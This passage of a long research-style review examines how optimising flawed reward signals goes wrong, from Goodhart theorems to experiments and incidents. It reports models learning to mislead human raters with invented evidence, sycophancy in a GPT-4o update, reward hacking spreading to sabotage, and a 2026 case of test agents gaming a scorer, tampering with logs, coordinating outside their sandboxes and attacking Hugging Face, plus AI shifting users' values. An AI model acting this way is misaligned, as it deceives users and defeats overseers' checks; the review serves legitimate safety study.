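rise in average error ≤ standard deviation of the error × √(chi-squared divergence)

If the standard deviation is 1 and the divergence is at most 0.01, the average error can rise by at most 0.1. If the average score rises by more than 0.1, the average true value must have risen too. The inequality requires the error to have a finite variance under the starting behaviour, but it doesn't require independence.

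The penalty can be weaker when the proxy correlates more closely with true value. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on this work, gives the strength of the penalty as σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy's scores and r is the correlation between proxy and true value under the starting behaviour. The strength is 0.44σ when r is 0.9 and 0.14σ when r is 0.99.

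According to a comment on *When is Goodhart catastrophic*, the penalty that provides this guarantee also stops a system from making any outcome vastly more likely than it was at the start, so it is probably useful only if the starting system is already capable. If a system begins with a one-in-a-billion chance of designing a cure for cancer, the penalty discourages the cure as strongly as it discourages an equally unlikely disaster.

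### Are errors independent of true value?

Critics of Kwa and Thomas mostly attacked the assumption of independence. One expected a proxy to work in ordinary situations and fail in unusual ones. For example, smiling faces normally indicate happy people, but they wouldn't in a world with far more lifelike dolls than humans. Similarly, an expert may judge honest research proposals well but still be fooled by one full of superhumanly clever manipulation.

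Another critic asked what happens if the score and the true value are unrelated functions. The error is then the difference between them, so it can't be independent of the true value. The error will probably be large where the score is highest.

Kwa agreed that independence was probably the weakest part of the argument. He still thought it natural to split a score into value and error, because the error can represent something valuable that the score misses or a way to trick the rater into giving a higher score. He hoped to replace independence with the weaker assumption that errors average to zero at every level of true value.

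Kwa and colleagues showed with a counterexample that this assumption is too weak. In their example, true value follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. Options with a true value between −1 and 1 have bell-curve errors with a standard deviation of 2, and all other options have no error. An option can score 10 by being worth 10, or by being worth at most 1 and having an error of at least 9. The second is vastly more likely, so selecting hard for high scores mostly yields mediocre options.

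The average true value approaches a limit of 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because options worth nearly 1 need the smallest errors to pass the cut-off. Their conclusion still holds. If every option had errors of this size, the average true value would keep rising, at a fifth of the rate of the score. Removing the errors from the best options makes the measure more accurate, but it also stops hard selection from helping.

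Selection can also do harm when errors are related to value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, distinguish a weak form of Goodhart's law, where too much optimisation is useless, from a strong form, where it is harmful. Majka and El-Mhamdi give an example of the strong form. The worst options tend to have the largest errors, much as the seller of a worthless product has the most reason to fake reviews. True value is never below 0 and averages 1 across all options. With one choice of settings, it averages about 0.0025 for options that score above 20 and 0.0001 for those above 100. In this family of examples, true value falls faster when the errors have lighter tails, so light tails aren't always safe.

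### When the measure leaves something out

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, study a measure that omits some of the things people care about. In their example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True value is the sum of these four quantities. Because users' attention is limited, the squares of the quantities can't add up to more than 100.

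Suppose revenue and engagement each start at 1, and diversity and well-being each start at 7, for a total of 16. The system maximises only revenue and engagement, and takes equally from the other two. The total rises to 20 when all four reach 5, then falls to about 14 as diversity and well-being drop to zero. The designers would see their measure, the sum of revenue and engagement, improve throughout, from 2 to 10 and then to about 14.

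The loss in this example is limited because neither omitted feature can fall below zero and the four features are added. If they were multiplied, as in Moorhouse and MacAskill's model of the future, the system would destroy all the value.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the loss can be unlimited under these conditions:

1. More of any feature is always better, but also uses up shared resources.
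2. The measure never changes, and the system eventually optimises it completely.
3. Pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or bad.
4. At least one omitted feature can fall low enough.

The system can then always free up resources by reducing something the measure ignores. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) summarises a related result by Wang and Huang, who later proved that an agent optimising a limited set of measured qualities must invest too little in the qualities left out.

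A commenter on the post about Goodhart's law found Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theorem unsurprising, since it assumes that every improvement requires giving up something else. In reality, some improvements produce more resources than they use. Healthier people can work more, for example, so spending on health may leave more resources for everything else. The objection is strongest while such opportunities remain. A very thorough optimiser might use them all up, and could then improve its score only by making something else worse.

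Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove two positive results. One is that if the system keeps every omitted feature at its present level, any improvement in a suitably chosen measure is a real improvement. But somebody would have to make the system protect a long list of features that nobody has written down. The restriction may also leave the system little room to improve anything. If diversity and well-being have to stay at 7, no attention is left to increase revenue and engagement.

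The other result concerns designers who keep updating the measure to cover the features where extra resources currently do the most good. In the example, revenue and engagement are the right features to measure from the start until all four features reach 5. The designers then need to change the measure or switch the system off. They can guarantee improvement this way only if the system doesn't waste resources, changes the world slowly enough for them to react, and doesn't prevent them from changing its goal.

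### How capable does the system have to be?

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, compare two robots that know nothing about what people want. One has an untrained neural network, so it falls over and lies on the floor. The other is superintelligent and maximises a goal chosen at random, so it rearranges the world into something nobody would recognise. Marklund et al. count an outcome as catastrophic if its expected value falls below a threshold between the values of these two cases.

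Under certain conditions, a capable enough system will provably cause a catastrophe by maximising almost any fixed measure of outcomes. To prevent this, the designer would have to supply an impractically large amount of information about what she wants. A choice between two answers provides at most one bit, so a million choices provide at most a million bits. This result applies only to measures that judge outcomes, and doesn't cover systems trained to imitate people's actions.

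Marklund and colleagues assume that the vast majority of outcomes are worth close to nothing. Yudkowsky makes a similar assumption when he argues that good futures are rare, and anyone who rejects it in his argument has the same reason to doubt it in this one. Marklund and colleagues also find that limiting a system's capabilities by the right amount can produce valuable results as well as prevent catastrophe. The system that does best when it considers 1,000 options is a simple example.

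A mild form of optimisation can be safe even with a poor proxy. Suppose a system looks back at its attempts at a task, keeps the successful ones and imitates them. *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026) compares what happens when the proxy decides which attempts count as successes with what happens when the correct standard does:

true gain using the proxy / true gain using the correct standard = (v′/v) × r

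Here v is how much the chance of success varies between actions, relative to its average, and v′ is the same quantity for the proxy. r is the correlation between the two standards' scores for the actions. If r is 0.5 and v′ is three times v, the proxy produces 1.5 times as much true improvement as the correct standard. This can happen when real success depends only slightly on what the system does, so the system learns little from imitating real successes.

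In any one situation, a single round of maximising the measure does harm only if r is negative. But the system behaves differently afterwards, and r may be lower in the next round.

### Which conditions do real ratings meet?

None of these theorems shows which conditions human ratings meet. To find out, researchers would need to know how large the errors are on options that no rater has seen, and whether those errors are related to true value. Independence is doubtful because raters share biases, and because trained models can get worse as optimisation continues, which light-tailed, independent errors wouldn't cause. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and true value are related in practice.

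| Condition | Effect of maximising the measure | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| The error is at most ε on every option | The chosen option is within 2ε of the best | Small |
| The average error is tiny, but one option in a million is a top-rated disaster | A limited search usually does well, and an exhaustive one finds the disaster | Small or total, depending on the search |
| Value and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal variance | True value rises by half the score | Half of the apparent gain |
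| Value and error are independent, and the error has a much heavier tail | The gain in true value disappears | All of the gain, but no harm |
| The worst options have the largest errors | True value can fall to its minimum | Total |
| A fixed measure omits a feature that competes for resources | The system sacrifices the omitted feature | Large, and unlimited if the feature can fall far enough |
| Designers update an incomplete measure in time | True value improves with each update | Small |
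| A limit on chi-squared divergence keeps the system near its starting behaviour | The average error can rise only slightly | Small, but large gains may also be out of reach |
| A very capable system maximises a fixed measure that contains too little information, and most outcomes are nearly worthless | The system brings about an outcome far worse than doing nothing | Large or total |

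## What has happened when AI models were trained on flawed feedback?

Researchers have trained many models on flawed feedback. Some became slightly less accurate, others learned to exploit the flaw, and some began to misbehave in unrelated tasks. Random errors have mostly caused small losses, but a model can learn to exploit errors that are always in the same direction.

### Random labels on images

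The sceptic in *And All the Shoggoths Merely Players* relies on a result about handwritten digits, the easiest of the three tests in *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* by Rolnick and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, their best network still classified over 85% of the test images correctly after training on ten random labels for every correct one. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, they tested at most five random labels for every correct one. At that level, the right label was among the network's five best guesses for over 70% of images.

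The researchers also tested biased errors. With 20 random labels for every correct one, about 14% of the labels on images of a given digit are right, and each wrong digit gets about 10%. When the researchers gradually increased one wrong digit's share, accuracy hardly changed until that digit was about as common as the correct one.

Networks could tolerate noisier labels when they had more data. A network needed about 2,000 correct labels to reach 90% accuracy on the digits when each correct label came with ten random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with fifty.

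These results don't transfer easily to human ratings. In the experiments, the chance of a wrong label could depend on the digit but not on the particular image, so a 4 that looked like a 9 was no more likely to be mislabeled than any other 4. Raters' mistakes do depend on the particular answer, as when most of them believe a false answer because it is stated confidently.

The researchers also tested their networks only on ordinary images. They did not search for the image to which a network would assign the highest probability of being a 4. Developers do roughly that kind of search when they train a language model to maximise a reward model's score.

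### Random errors in comparisons

Preference data are harder to study, because human comparisons are expensive and nobody knows the true quality of most answers. Researchers therefore often replace people with a large "gold" reward model. They treat its scores as the true quality of each answer and train smaller proxy models on the comparisons it labels.

In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used this method to test the effect of noisy comparisons. In one version, their gold model always picked the answer it scored higher. In the other, it picked at random with probabilities given by the Bradley-Terry formula, and so chose the lower-scored answer in 33.6% of 300,000 comparisons. The researchers then collected 8,192 answers to each of 128 new questions and checked the gold scores of the answers each proxy scored highest.

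With clean labels, the largest improvement over an average answer closely followed the formula

improvement = a + b × √(log M)

where M is the number of comparisons and a and b are constants. This grows very slowly. When M rises from 600 to 300,000, √(log M) rises only from about 2.5 to 3.6.

The same formula still worked with a third of the choices reversed, accounting for 95% to 96% of the differences between proxies trained on different amounts of data, compared with 97% to 99% for clean labels. So the proxies kept improving with more data in much the same way, although they could still be worse at every amount of data. The noise was also fairly harmless, because the Bradley-Terry formula mostly reverses choices between answers of nearly equal quality, where a mistake matters little, and the reversals didn't favour any type of answer.

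Theoretical work also suggests that performance declines gradually. For models trained for a limited number of steps, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (2025) derives how performance on new cases falls as the rate of mislabelled or uncertain comparisons rises.

A weak judge's mistakes may be more harmful than random reversals, because the judge tends to miss the same difficult things each time. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) simulated unreliable supervision, partly by having small language models provide the example answers and the comparisons. They concluded that repeatedly improving the examples mattered more than training on the comparisons. If so, developers with unreliable raters might do better to use them to correct training examples than to score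 a model's answers.

### A rising score and falling quality

The best-known experiment on optimising a learned reward comes from OpenAI. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) used a gold model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) to label answers, and trained proxies with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. The gold model always marked the answer it scored higher as the better one, so the labels contained no mistakes, and any fault in a proxy came from its size or from the limited data.

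The researchers optimised against the proxies in two ways. In best-of-n sampling, a language model writes n answers and the proxy picks its favourite. In reinforcement learning, the proxy's scores change the language model itself. In both cases the proxy's score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and then fell. These formulas described the gold score well:

best-of-n: gold score = d × (α − β × d)

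reinforcement learning: gold score = d × (α − β × log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence from the model's starting behaviour, α measures how quickly quality rises at first, and β measures how strongly further optimisation lowers it. If α is 1 and β is 0.2, the gold score under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5 and returns to its starting level of 0 when d is 5. Under reinforcement learning, the formula implies that a model loses all its gains at about 2.7 times the distance at which its gold score peaks.

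Gao and colleagues found the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it still held when they tested it up to 60,000.

With larger proxies and more data, the gold score peaked higher and declined more slowly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size did little better than chance. A larger language model gained less from the training, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same distance from its starting behaviour. Like stopping training early, a KL penalty kept the model closer to that starting behaviour, but the answers at any given distance were no better than without the penalty. The researchers warn that this finding may depend on their training settings.

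The decline in the gold score rules out the most reassuring case from the theorems, in which value and error follow independent bell curves, because the score would then have kept rising. Gao and colleagues think the main cause was the extremal form of Goodhart's law. For example, longer answers may be better throughout the training data, so the proxy learns to give them higher scores and keeps doing so after the extra words have stopped helping.

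Moderate optimisation still improved the answers, so developers who could see the gold score would stop at the peak. In practice they have to judge quality by asking people, who make mistakes. Gao and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is that the experiment left out the gap between what raters choose and what people want. They also expect their formulas to fail for systems capable enough to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

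Developers can periodically collect fresh comparisons and train a new proxy. Gao and colleagues calculated that doing this in k equal stages would raise the final gold score by β × d × log k under reinforcement learning, if α and β stayed the same and the distances added up. They didn't test this prediction.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in methods that skip the separate reward model. They used GPT-4's verdicts to measure quality, and the reinforcement learning formula fitted these methods too. Correcting for answer length didn't stop the decline in quality and may have made it worse.

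Aouad and colleagues add a rule for how far to optimise. In their theory, the KL divergence that developers can safely allow grows only with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Collecting 500 times as many comparisons, 300,000 instead of 600, would therefore only about double the safe divergence. They also cite studies in which using several reward models together, or scoring uncertain answers cautiously, reduced the damage.

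### More convincing but no more correct

Gao and colleagues left out raters' mistakes, but *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested their effect in experiments with real people. The researchers trained two models of about 7 billion parameters each, one to answer questions about long passages and argue for its answers, and the other to write programs. They could check correctness independently because careful readers had already worked out the right answers to the questions without a time limit, and each program came with an average of 34 tests.

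For the reading task, the researchers trained one reward model on people's judgments of similar arguments and another on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two models' answers. There wasn't enough human data on programs, so they rewarded any program that passed its two simplest tests. They chose this reward because people in a pilot study had judged programs by writing a few simple tests. Its correlation with people's verdicts was 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between different people's verdicts.

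After the model was trained, 35 experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten computer science or electronic engineering students had ten minutes to judge each program. They earned more for correct judgments and didn't know whether the original or the trained model had produced an output.

| | Reading, similar judgments | Reading, Chatbot Arena | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
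| Change in the share of outputs people approved | +6.0 points | +9.4 points | +14.3 points |
| Share of people's verdicts that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs that people approved | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved. After one of the training runs, the readers were wrong on more than half of the reading questions, which is worse than chance because each question had two possible answers.

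The students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they hadn't become careless. But the programs had become harder to read, and many wrong ones passed every test the students wrote. In one example, the trained model's program passed all of the student's tests but only 26.8% of the official ones, compared with 58.3% for the original model's program. In the reading task, the trained model invented more persuasive evidence. In one case, it defended a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up quotations and economic figures, and the reader accepted the figures as proof.

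To check that the flawed reward was responsible, Wen and colleagues also trained models on true correctness. These models gave more correct answers, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. This is strong evidence that a model can learn raters' weaknesses from an ordinary training signal, as Yudkowsky's argument requires. The programming model had never seen the students' tests, so it also fooled people who had no part in its training.

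The experiment is much less informative about whether errors lead to disaster. The models produced persuasive mistakes, but they didn't try to control the people judging them. The tasks were also hard to judge in the time allowed, as the high error rates before training show. Wen and colleagues didn't test whether more capable evaluators would be harder to fool.

The problem was hard to detect. Other researchers had deliberately trained a model to write flawed programs when it saw a certain trigger, and had detected this almost perfectly from activity inside the network, with a score of 99.3% where guessing gives 50%. Wen and colleagues tried a similar method on their own model, and it did little better than guessing. A method's success at catching deliberately planted faults may therefore be weak evidence that it can catch faults that arise by accident.

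### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, that had been trained with a flawed reward. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, more recent data, and an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

The new model became noticeably more sycophantic, meaning it tried to please users at the expense of honesty or their interests. It flattered them, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the new signal had probably made the problem worse because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It didn't publish a test that separates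 the effect of the new signal from that of the other changes.

Before its release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and a small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process. It gave more weight to the positive figures than to the testers' impressions. The trial with users was not an independent check, because it measured much the same thing as the new reward.

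OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday, after monitoring how people were using the model, the company had decided the model's behaviour wasn't acceptable. That night it changed the instructions the model receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), its first statement about the problem, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

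This harm was correctable because the company still had the old model and the new one couldn't stop the company from switching back. But the correction came quickly partly because the flattery was obvious. The company might have taken much longer to notice a model that had learned to give pleasant but slightly wrong medical advice, and people who had acted on that advice couldn't always have undone what they did.

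### Can a narrow flaw spread?

The sycophantic model misbehaved in roughly the way its reward encouraged. In other experiments, a flaw in one kind of task has changed how a model behaves almost everywhere.

In 2025 Betley and colleagues further trained normally well-behaved language models on code with security holes. The models learned to write insecure code, and also gave toxic and otherwise harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), this effect, known as emergent misalignment, was strongest in GPT-4o and one of the Qwen models. It didn't appear after training on secure code, or on insecure code presented as teaching material.

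The second control is more surprising because it suggests that insecure code alone isn't enough to corrupt a model. If it were, the teaching material should have had the same effect. A natural explanation is that the models learned from why the code was provided. An assistant that gives a user dangerous code without warning is careless or malicious, while a teacher who shows students the same code is neither. A model that learns to act carelessly or maliciously in one task may do so in others.

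Newer models show the effect as well. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) compares GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models without extra training, after training on secure code, and after training on insecure code. The researchers asked each version eight open-ended questions 30 times, and GPT-4o graded the answers. Training on insecure code lowered the grades for all four models.

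Training on risky financial data had a similar effect in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026), raising one Llama model's share of misaligned answers from 0% to 40.7%. The researchers then tried to repair the model by adjusting its internal activity in a direction associated with honesty. Two versions of this method raised its score on an honesty test well above the original model's, but 24.2% and 20.8% of its answers were still misaligned. A developer who tested only for honesty might have thought the repair was complete.

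Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, found that the damage varied between questions, and that a model's internal activity on a question before the harmful training could help predict how badly it would answer afterwards. They also tried different training schedules to look for a model that learned the narrow task equally well but behaved better elsewhere. They found no strong example.

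These experiments show that an error in training can spread to behaviour the training didn't cover, which counts against the idea that slightly wrong feedback must produce slightly wrong behaviour. But the researchers chose datasets full of bad behaviour, whereas ordinary preference data contain scattered mistakes among many good choices. The results don't show how many bad examples it takes to change a model's general behaviour.

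### When cheating in training spreads

Developers could also corrupt a model without choosing bad examples. A model might find a way during training to get a high score without doing the task, for instance by making a program's tests pass without fixing the program. This is called reward hacking, and training reinforces it each time it works.

Anthropic's November 2025 post *From shortcuts to sabotage* studied the effects of training on flawed feedback. According to a summary on Longterm Wiki, its main conclusion is that misalignment can arise from ordinary optimisation, without anyone trying to cause it. The concern is that a model may learn to cheat in coding tasks and then generalise to other bad behaviour, including sabotage. Emergent misalignment would then not require a dataset of bad examples, because the model would produce them itself.

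Developers can close the loopholes they find, but they can't be sure they have found them all. They can also try to change what a model learns from exploiting one. In a method called inoculation, they tell the model during training that it is allowed to use the loophole. Using it then no longer breaks the rules, much as insecure code doesn't betray the user when it is presented as teaching material.

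Zvi Mowshowitz argues in *Reward Mismatches in RL Cause Emergent Misalignment* that inoculation makes sense, even though it sounds as if it should make cheating worse. A model can learn how to do something, or to predict what doing it would look like, without becoming inclined to do it, as long as training keeps these things clearly separate, just as an apprentice locksmith can learn to open other people's locks without becoming a burglar. Mowshowitz doubts that the method would fully work on a sufficiently advanced system, but he also doubts that the original problem would fully carry over to one.

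Even where inoculation works, it only keeps the cheating from spreading to other behavior. The reward is still wrong, and the model still learns to exploit it. If the reward is based on human ratings, users still get the persuasive mistakes that Wen and colleagues found.

### Agents that pursued an automated scorer

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Agents are AI systems that carry out long tasks on computers by themselves, and these were taking a test of hacking skill called ExploitGym.

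Two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes an attack lasting several days, which the agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. About 1,200 agents used the board, although each was supposed to work in its own isolated environment.

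According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), also titled *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents found a way to cheat on the whole test within four hours. They then spent days trying to get the automated scorer to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs. The investigators thought the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked.

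No person was rating these agents, so the incident doesn't show that biased human ratings lead to attacks on the raters. It is more relevant to the disagreement about whether trained systems pursue their scores. Davis had pointed out that GPT-4 could describe bribing a rater but didn't seem to try it, and Turner denied that training generally makes a system care about its score. The agents in July 2026 worked hard to influence how a program scored them.

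A milder explanation is that agents trying to pass a test may cheat because they have taken the task too literally, and may have no interest in scores once the test is over. The harm to Hugging Face would have been the same either way, but an agent that cares about scores in general would be dangerous in many more situations than one that misunderstood a single task.

OpenAI published its findings on the same day as the independent report (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). The company said it found on 20 July, a week after the attack ended and four days after Hugging Face made it public, that its agents were probably responsible. With GPT-4o, OpenAI had noticed the problem itself within days by watching how people used its product.

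## What if the learning system changes the values it learns?

The theorems and experiments described so far mostly treat people's values as fixed. But a system rewarded for approval can raise its score either by giving people more of what they value or by changing them so that they approve more easily. Changing people works even if the ratings contain no mistakes, because a user who has come to love flattery is reporting her preferences accurately when she rates flattering answers highly.

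*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The developers trained the assistant to maximise her future satisfaction, and during training it learned that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and feeling satisfied, which might have horrified her when she first asked for help.

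### Whose ratings should count?

In ordinary reinforcement learning, one reward function scores everything the system does. Carroll and colleagues instead use a separate reward function, R_θ, for each state of mind θ (theta) a person could be in. R_θ represents the ratings the person gives in that state, and the system's actions can affect which state comes next.

Their simplest example has two states of mind. Each day, a system either leaves Bob alone or shows him conspiracy theories. If it shows him the theories, he believes them the next day. If it leaves him alone, he returns to his natural state. He rates the two actions like this:

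| | Leave Bob alone | Show him the theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

These ratings also cover days when Bob is in the other state. Natural Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories even if he comes to believe them, and influenced Bob would want to see them even if he stopped believing them.

Suppose Bob starts out natural and the system runs for three days. The total score depends on whose ratings count:

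| Whose ratings count | Leave him alone every day | Show him the theories every day |
|---|---|---|
| Bob's at the start | 30 | −300 |
| Bob's on each day | 30 | −100 + 100 + 100 = 100 |
| Bob's at the end | 30 | 300 |

If the system counts the rating Bob gives each day, it does better by turning him into a conspiracy theorist whenever the period is three days or longer. Carroll and colleagues think recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning are close to this case, because they count each click as it happens.

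Even a single day is enough if only Bob's final ratings count. Carroll and colleagues compare this to standard training on human feedback, where people judge an answer after reading it, so an answer can score well by persuading or flattering the reader. They note that both comparisons rely on simplifying assumptions.

Counting Bob's initial ratings seems to solve the problem only because he started out natural. If he had started out as a believer, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he changed his mind. Updating the reward model might not help, because Bob the believer would repeat that he wants the theories. Carroll and colleagues call this "reward lock-in".

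A system that follows someone's initial values can also change them. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. If his assistant gets him to write, he comes to hate being a poet. The assistant should still keep him writing if it goes by his original ratings.

Developers could try making the system short-sighted. If it considered only one day at a time, it would leave natural Bob alone, because influencing him loses 100 points on the first day. But a short-sighted recommender is rewarded for showing clickbait, because it gets the click now even if the user trusts it less later. According to Carroll and colleagues, this was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer time horizons.

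### The same numbers with the opposite answer

Carroll and colleagues then give a different example with the same numbers. Diana is tired and lying on her couch, scrolling through bad news, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to exercise. While tired, she rates a nudge at −100 and being left alone at +10. Once she has exercised, she rates a nudge at +100 and being left alone at −100.

Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the other system to leave Bob alone. No rule that uses only the ratings can do both, because the ratings are identical. A designer has to use other information, such as the fact that exercise is good for Diana and conspiracy theories are false.

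If Bob really hates the idea of becoming a conspiracy theorist, he could lower his rating of it to −1,000, but that wouldn't settle the matter. Influenced Bob could then raise his own rating to +1,000, and the two could go on choosing more extreme numbers forever.

A more cautious rule lets the system act only if every self a person could become would prefer the result to having no such system. This protects Bob, but it also stops the trainer from ever nudging Diana. Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards and find that each can permit bad influence or forbid too much. Their examples are tiny and use no data from real people, so they show that each standard can fail but not how often. The researchers are still cautiously optimistic, because people often manage, without any theory, to help friends whose wishes change.

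### Wanting only what you can get

Philosophers call preferences that people fit to their circumstances "adaptive preferences". Jon Elster (2016) uses the term in *Sour grapes*, first published in 1983, for preferences like the fox's in La Fontaine's fable. The starving fox can't reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are too green.

Elster uses adaptive preferences, in which people stop wanting what they can't have, to criticise the utilitarian idea that a society should be judged by how well it satisfies people's wants. On that view, a fox who thinks the grapes are sour only because he can't have them loses nothing if someone keeps him away from them. Elster adds that if people's preferences adapted without limit, the theory would give no guidance, because whatever anyone did would satisfy them. A system that maximises approval would benefit from making people's preferences this adaptable,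 since people would then approve of whatever it did.

In *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Options*, Martha Nussbaum (2012) describes talking with severely malnourished women in a desert area of Andhra Pradesh, India. Their village had no reliable clean water, but until a government programme arrived, they hadn't considered themselves malnourished and had apparently felt no anger about their situation. A woman called Jayamma earned less than men for heavier work at a brick kiln. She didn't protest, because she thought nothing could be done. A machine that learned these women's values from their complaints would have found little to improve.

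Nussbaum rejects two extreme responses. One, which she calls subjective welfarism, gives all existing preferences equal standing, so if Jayamma accepts her wages, her pay should stay the same. The other, platonism, treats what people want as irrelevant to what is good for them. Nussbaum instead starts from a list of capabilities that she argues everyone should have, such as being able to protect one's body from violence, and gives people's desires a smaller, supporting role.

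Critics ask what gives Nussbaum the right to tell other women what is good for them. She answers, in part, that governments should only make these options available, and women can decline them. Rosa Terlazzo (2014) adds in *The Perfectionism of Nussbaum's Adaptive Preferences* that Nussbaum never clearly explains what makes a preference adaptive.

Bruckner (2009) argues in *In defense of adaptive preferences* that many adaptive preferences are rational. For example, a runner who loses a leg and comes to love chess has fitted her preferences to her circumstances, but there's nothing wrong with her love of chess. Bruckner proposes to separate good adaptive preferences from bad ones by how the person herself appraises them. This test works well for the chess player but less well for influenced Bob, who may be delighted with his new beliefs.

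### Choices that change the chooser

People also face this problem when nobody is manipulating them. The philosopher L. A. Paul's best-known example is the choice to have a child. Someone who has never been a parent can't know what it will be like for her, and the experience may change what she cares about. So she can't simply work out which option she would value more.

One reply is that she can estimate her own reaction, like any other uncertain fact, from the reports of parents who resemble her. Paul objects that someone who makes such a personal decision from statistics about other people isn't choosing authentically. Even if a machine could predict the woman's reaction perfectly, she would still have to decide whether her present or future values should count.

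Richard Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, describes facing this question while deciding whether to adopt a child. He argues that a person should treat herself as a collective of past, present and future selves. She should give each self's values a weight and pick the option with the highest weighted average.

Suppose a woman now rates adopting at 40 and staying childless at 60. If she adopts, she will later rate adopting at 90. If she doesn't, she will still rate staying childless at 60. With equal weight on her present and future ratings, adopting scores 65, which is higher than the 60 for staying childless. With three-quarters of the weight on her present ratings, adopting scores 52.5, which is lower.

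The weights therefore need a justification, and Bob's case shows how much can depend on them. Suppose each of Bob's selves counts in proportion to how long it exists. Influenced Bob exists on two of the three days, so showing the theories every day scores

⅔ × 300 − ⅓ × 300 = 100

while leaving Bob alone scores 30. A persuader can then justify almost any influence by acting early and creating a self that approves. Pettigrew's method could give less weight to selves that result from manipulation, but someone would first have to say what counts as manipulation. It also assumes that 100 points mean the same to both Bobs, and Carroll and colleagues note that philosophers and economists dispute such comparisons.

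### How well can AI systems persuade people?

Real people are harder to change than Bob, who changes completely in a day. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four persuasion experiments with 6,923 people and 18,978 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or an AI, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

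The researchers recruited strong opponents for the AI, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the topics, prepared for about eight hours and earned more if they persuaded more. The debaters shifted people's agreement by 8.3 points compared with the control group, and the AI systems shifted it by 4.6 points more. In another experiment, people could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by 7 pence.

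The AI's advantage seems to come mostly from the amount of information it provides. It made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation. When the researchers limited its messages to human length and speed, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had received extra coaching. False claims were about as persuasive as true ones. How strongly people felt that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the claims were inaccurate.

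In September 2026, the researchers asked the participants again. Of those who had discussed policies, 2,782 answered, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared after about four and a half months.

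A two-point effect is small, but it came from conversations that typically lasted 14 minutes. The study doesn't show whether such effects build up in people who talk to an assistant every day for years. The participants had also chosen to take part in online studies, and other people may be less willing to listen to a machine.

### Changing an opinion and changing a value

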